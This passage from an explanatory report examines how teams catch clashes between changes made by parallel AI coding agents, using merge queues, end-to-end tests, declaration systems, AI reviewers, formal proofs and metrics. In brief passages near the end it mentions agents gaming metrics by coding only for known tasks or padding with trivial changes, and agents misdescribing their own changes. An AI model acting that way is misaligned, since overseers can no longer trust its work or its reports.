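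This catches the call that supplies no currency in languages where the build checks such calls. It catches the outdated price only if the project already has a test for it, because the queue adds no tests.

Queues also take time. If a full test run takes 20 minutes, testing 50 changes one after another takes almost 17 hours. The queue can start all the runs at once by testing each change as if every earlier one will pass, but a failure near the front then wastes most of the runs behind it.

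To measure the mistakes a merge queue makes, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BulkPR-Bench*, wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real projects and designed some to interact. A group of interacting changes scored zero if the queue merged an unsafe combination. Otherwise, the score depended on how many of the safely mergeable changes the queue merged. An ordinary merge queue averaged 47.8%, compared with 19.0% for merging nothing. On groups containing an interaction that the project's tests couldn't detect, the queue scored 5.4%.

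That last figure was almost bound to be low, because the queue relies entirely on tests and the researchers built those interactions so that the tests would miss them. It doesn't show how common such interactions are. A queue can also reject good work. If one pull request makes the price function require a currency and another makes the checkout supply one, each breaks the program without the other, so a queue that tests them one at a time rejects both.

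### Tests that cross features

A queue becomes more useful when some of its tests use several features in one task, as a customer would. Programmers call these end-to-end tests. One for the shop might go like this:

1. Put a $30 lamp and a $20 mug in the basket.
2. Apply a 10% discount code and pay. Check that the charge is $45.
3. Return the lamp. Check that the refund is $27.
4. Return the mug. Check that the two refunds add up to $45.

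A test of discounts alone would stop at step 2. A test of refunds alone would probably buy the goods at full price and check that the customer gets it all back. Both would pass in a shop that refunds the list price. The longer test fails at step 3, where the refund is $30. If the error went unnoticed, a customer who returned everything would end up $5 ahead.

Writing such a test can also expose a decision that nobody has made. Suppose the code instead takes $5 off orders over $40, and the customer returns only the lamp. The shop could refund $27, the lamp's share of what the customer paid, or $25, because the mug alone doesn't qualify for the discount. If nobody decides, the agent that builds refunds may choose one rule and the agent that builds order summaries the other.

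A task that uses five features includes ten pairs of features, so a shop with 20 features and 190 pairs needs at least 19 such tasks to include every pair. To catch a clash, a task's checks have to depend on how the two features interact, and the clash may appear only when the customer uses them in a particular order.

End-to-end tests are also slow, sometimes fail for unrelated reasons such as a network delay, and often don't show which change caused the failure. They are more useful if someone other than the features' author writes them, for the same reason that building Linux tested the agents' `make` better than their own test suite did.

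### Which combinations to check first

Fifty parallel changes form 1,225 pairs. Running a ten-minute test suite on every pair would take 204 hours of computing, so it would help to know which pairs to test first. Subramanian and colleagues looked for clues in 715 pairs of agents' pull requests, 167 of which had text conflicts.

Checking only pairs that edit the same file would have missed 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), because agents start from different versions of the program. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and edits the checkout page. On Tuesday, somebody else merges a rewrite of that page into the shared program. On Wednesday, a second agent starts from the new version and edits only the email code. The two agents edited different files, but the second agent's branch contains the rewritten checkout page, which conflicts with the first agent's edit.

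The researchers got better results from 12 facts about each pair, including the age of each branch and whether one branch's history included changes to a file that the other agent had edited. They tested two ways of ranking pairs by these facts on 497 pairs from projects they had not used to build the rankings. Checking the top tenth of pairs found about a third of the conflicts, the top third 81% to 83%, and the top half 97%.

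A team doesn't need the ranking to find text conflicts. Merging two branches to see whether they conflict typically takes 0.02 seconds, so all 1,225 pairs would take under a minute, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking them all. Ranking could save time on slow checks such as running the tests, where trying only the top third would cut 204 hours to 68. But the researchers tested it only on text conflicts, so there is no evidence yet that it would rank a pair like the cache and the bulk update near the top.

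### Declaring changes in advance

All these checks come after agents have written the code. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, describes a system that looks for clashes beforehand:

1. Before editing, an agent declares which version of the code it is starting from, what it will edit, what it might also need to edit and what it relies on.
2. A fixed set of rules, with no AI model involved, compares this with the declarations of the other active agents. The agent may then start, or it has to wait or change its plan.
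3. If the agent later needs something it listed as a possible edit, the system repeats the comparison before allowing the edit.
4. The system blocks edits that the agent never declared.
5. If one agent changes something that another relies on, the system marks the second agent's work as out of date.

A declaration can name a concept, such as "stored prices", as well as a file. If the cache agent declares that it relies on stored prices and the other agent declares that it will change them, the rules can connect the two declarations. If each agent lists only its files, both may start without delay and produce the outdated price. In STALE, an accurate description of the other change prevented most failures, but here the agents have to write the description before the code exists.

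Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of features from CooperBench.

| Arrangement | Pairs where both features worked | Pairs done one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Claim Plane, possible edits reserved from the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Claim Plane, possible edits reserved when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 |

The perfect score came from a version that never let two agents work at once, so it is little evidence about how to make parallel work safe. Two arrangements ran every pair in sequence, but one passed all six pairs and the other passed four. Claim Plane's limits on what each agent may edit could explain some of that difference, but with only six pairs and one attempt at each, it could easily be chance. Nikolaev calls the trial a check that the mechanism runs and says it is too small for comparisons. The agents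 also had help that real ones wouldn't get, because their starting information pointed to the parts of the code that the known solutions changed.

The main drawback is delay, which Subramanian and colleagues estimated by replaying the histories of 97 projects in a simulation. Doing all the work one change at a time lengthened the typical project's schedule by 167%. Delaying only the changes that seemed likely to edit the same files removed about 92% of those overlaps and lengthened the schedule by 65%. However, changes to the same file can be compatible in behaviour, and changes to different files can clash.

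### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer takes a change and the surrounding code and returns comments, without needing declarations or new tests. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave AI reviewers those pull requests without telling them that each contained a bug.

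In its top five comments, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more useful because it measures what the AI adds to human review. The researchers also report that people and the AI together would catch 82.1%, but they calculated this from the benchmark's design and didn't observe the two working together. The benchmark was built so that people had caught half the bugs, and the AI caught 64.2% of the rest.

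Detection by the same reviewers dropped by up to 25.5% in two large company codebases. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible. A misfit between parts usually isn't visible in the changed lines.

Results on security flaws support the same conclusion. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Across all eight, they found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but under four in ten when it was spread over five or more. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation.

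Giving a reviewer more to read doesn't necessarily help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that adding unstructured file contents made models worse at finding problems that depended on context. Reviewers can also be too quick to believe what they read. In one of the open-source cases, every model accepted a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request both described it as working as intended. An agent that misunderstands a task may write a similarly misleading description of its own change.

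*BulkPR-Bench* provides the closest test of AI review across several changes. Six models could read all or nearly all of a project's waiting pull requests together and had to choose which to merge. They identified 35% to 58% of the important relations between changes, weighted by how much each mattered. They almost always respected the relations they had written down, and when Xiong and colleagues gave them the correct list of relations, scores rose by 22 to 50 points. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be noticing that two changes are related. GPT-5.4 scored 32.4% on the interactions that tests couldn't detect, far above the merge queue's 5.4%. But 69.8% of the models' runs included at least one unsafe merge, though that is a strict measure for a queue of more than 30 changes.

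AI reviewers are even weaker at catching problems that depend on unwritten design knowledge. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the instruction files that tell agents how a project works. The reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised.

### False reports and shared blind spots

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI reviewers report faults that don't exist, partly because people find it hard to agree on what counts as a fault. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to judge the same comments by GPT-5-mini. One judged 98% of them useful, another 79% and the third 42%. Human experts who labelled a different sample agreed with each other only 48% to 75% of the time.

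A high share of useful comments also doesn't show that a review tool catches most defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist had 78% of its comments judged useful on average, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best of the older models in this study found about a third. The two strongest models did about as well on the 19 interface and integration defects as on the others, but the researchers had already removed defects that a model judged impossible to infer from the code change. These probably included many of the conflicts with distant code that would matter most here.

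Every comment also takes time to read. Opus 5 wrote about six per change, so the shop's 100 weekly changes would produce about 600 comments. At a minute each, reading them would take ten of the team's 40 review hours. This could be one reason why, in the survey by Newman and colleagues, reviewers who used AI had no less difficulty keeping up.

Teams often worry that a model will overlook its own mistakes when it reviews its own code. Neither of the two large benchmarks tests this, because their bugs came from the histories of existing projects. They do contain some indirect evidence, since all eight models missed the same 23 security flaws. If their misses were independent, the expected number would be about 0.05. The models clearly share weaknesses, although some flaws may be hard for any reviewer, including a person.

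Reviewing code with different models may not catch many more bugs than reviewing it repeatedly with one. In the study of open-source bugs, three reviews by one model together found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 53.6% of those they had missed. Three reviews by different models found 66.8% and 52.8%. To test directly whether models are worse at finding faults in their own code, researchers could have several models write code, then compare how many faults each finds in its own work and in similar work by the others.

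### What a proof adds

Tests try only some inputs, and a reviewer may overlook a fault. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case the statement covers, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. This used to take too much work for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

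Claude turned each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a statement about all possible inputs up to a set size, then proved that statement for the compiled code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the limit as 64 megabytes and the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

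These proofs rule out memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, but not misfits in general. A shop's software could be proven memory-safe and still show yesterday's price, because reading an old copy of a price is a safe use of memory.

To rule out the outdated price, someone has to state that rule too. One version is that, for every item *i*, after any sequence of operations:

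copy(*i*) is empty, or copy(*i*) = stored(*i*)

The proof must show that the rule holds at the start and that no operation can break it. Looking up a price copies the stored value, so the two are equal. The ordinary update changes the stored value and empties the copy. The bulk update changes the stored value from $100 to $80 but leaves the copy at $100, so the proof fails at that operation. It would fail even if nobody had written a test that combines the cache with a bulk update. But the team must first state the rule, and it must check the proof again whenever someone adds an operation.

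Anthropic's project included at least one property of this more useful kind. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Other programs that follow the standard rely on this. People had already agreed on the format, so the property to prove was clear. The shop's discount codes and vouchers have no such standard, and a proof can't settle whether they should expire under the same rules.

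Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes stating the right properties. Their employer, a verification company, benefits if customers think stating properties needs experts, but the outdated price supports their point. They also warn that some proofs cover a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the real code. Anthropic avoided much of this risk by working on compiled code. Proof can also complement AI review. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a team verifying parts of the Monad blockchain reports finding bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

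### Measures that are harder to inflate

A team could measure its software's progress by counting the customer tasks that work from start to finish, such as buying goods with a discount and returning them. Adding a voucher system that clashes with refunds would lower this count but raise the number of merged pull requests.

The score can still mislead if agents know the tasks, because they may write code that handles those tasks and little else, like the program in AgentSWE that worked only on its two practice cases. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly helps. A fixed list of tasks also covers a smaller share of the program as the program grows. The 19 tasks that might cover every pair among 20 features leave most pairs untested once there are 40, so a steady score of 100% could hide a growing number of clashes.

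Reversed changes are easier to count, but the reversal rate depends on how many harmless changes the team makes. If the team reverses 5 of 100 changes, the rate is 5%. If agents then add 100 spelling corrections, the rate falls to 2.5%, although the number of bad changes is the same. The rate also leaves out faulty changes that the team repairs instead of reversing, or never notices.

Counts of later repairs and reversals need a baseline for comparison, as Cate (2026) found in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*. Cate had Claude turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 merged pull requests. The checks found around 700 issues, 71% of which neither human nor AI reviewers had raised. Claude could trace 345 of the unraised issues forward, and in 20 cases somebody later fixed or reversed the same lines. Other new code in the same pull requests would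 have led to about 17 such cases, so the unraised issues had little visible effect, at least within the two to 42 days that Cate could follow each change. Cate points out that this method doesn't count slower harms, such as a mismatch in architecture that makes the next change harder.

The number of failures reported after release is the measure closest to what customers care about, but it also falls when fewer people use the software, the company releases less often, or customers stop reporting problems. Recent releases also look better than old ones because their faults have had less time to appear. Comparing each release at the same age, say 60 days, and dividing failures by the number of tasks customers attempted would remove some of these distortions. If a customer pays yesterday's price without noticing, the purchase would still count as a success unless the company also compares what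 it charged with what it meant to charge.
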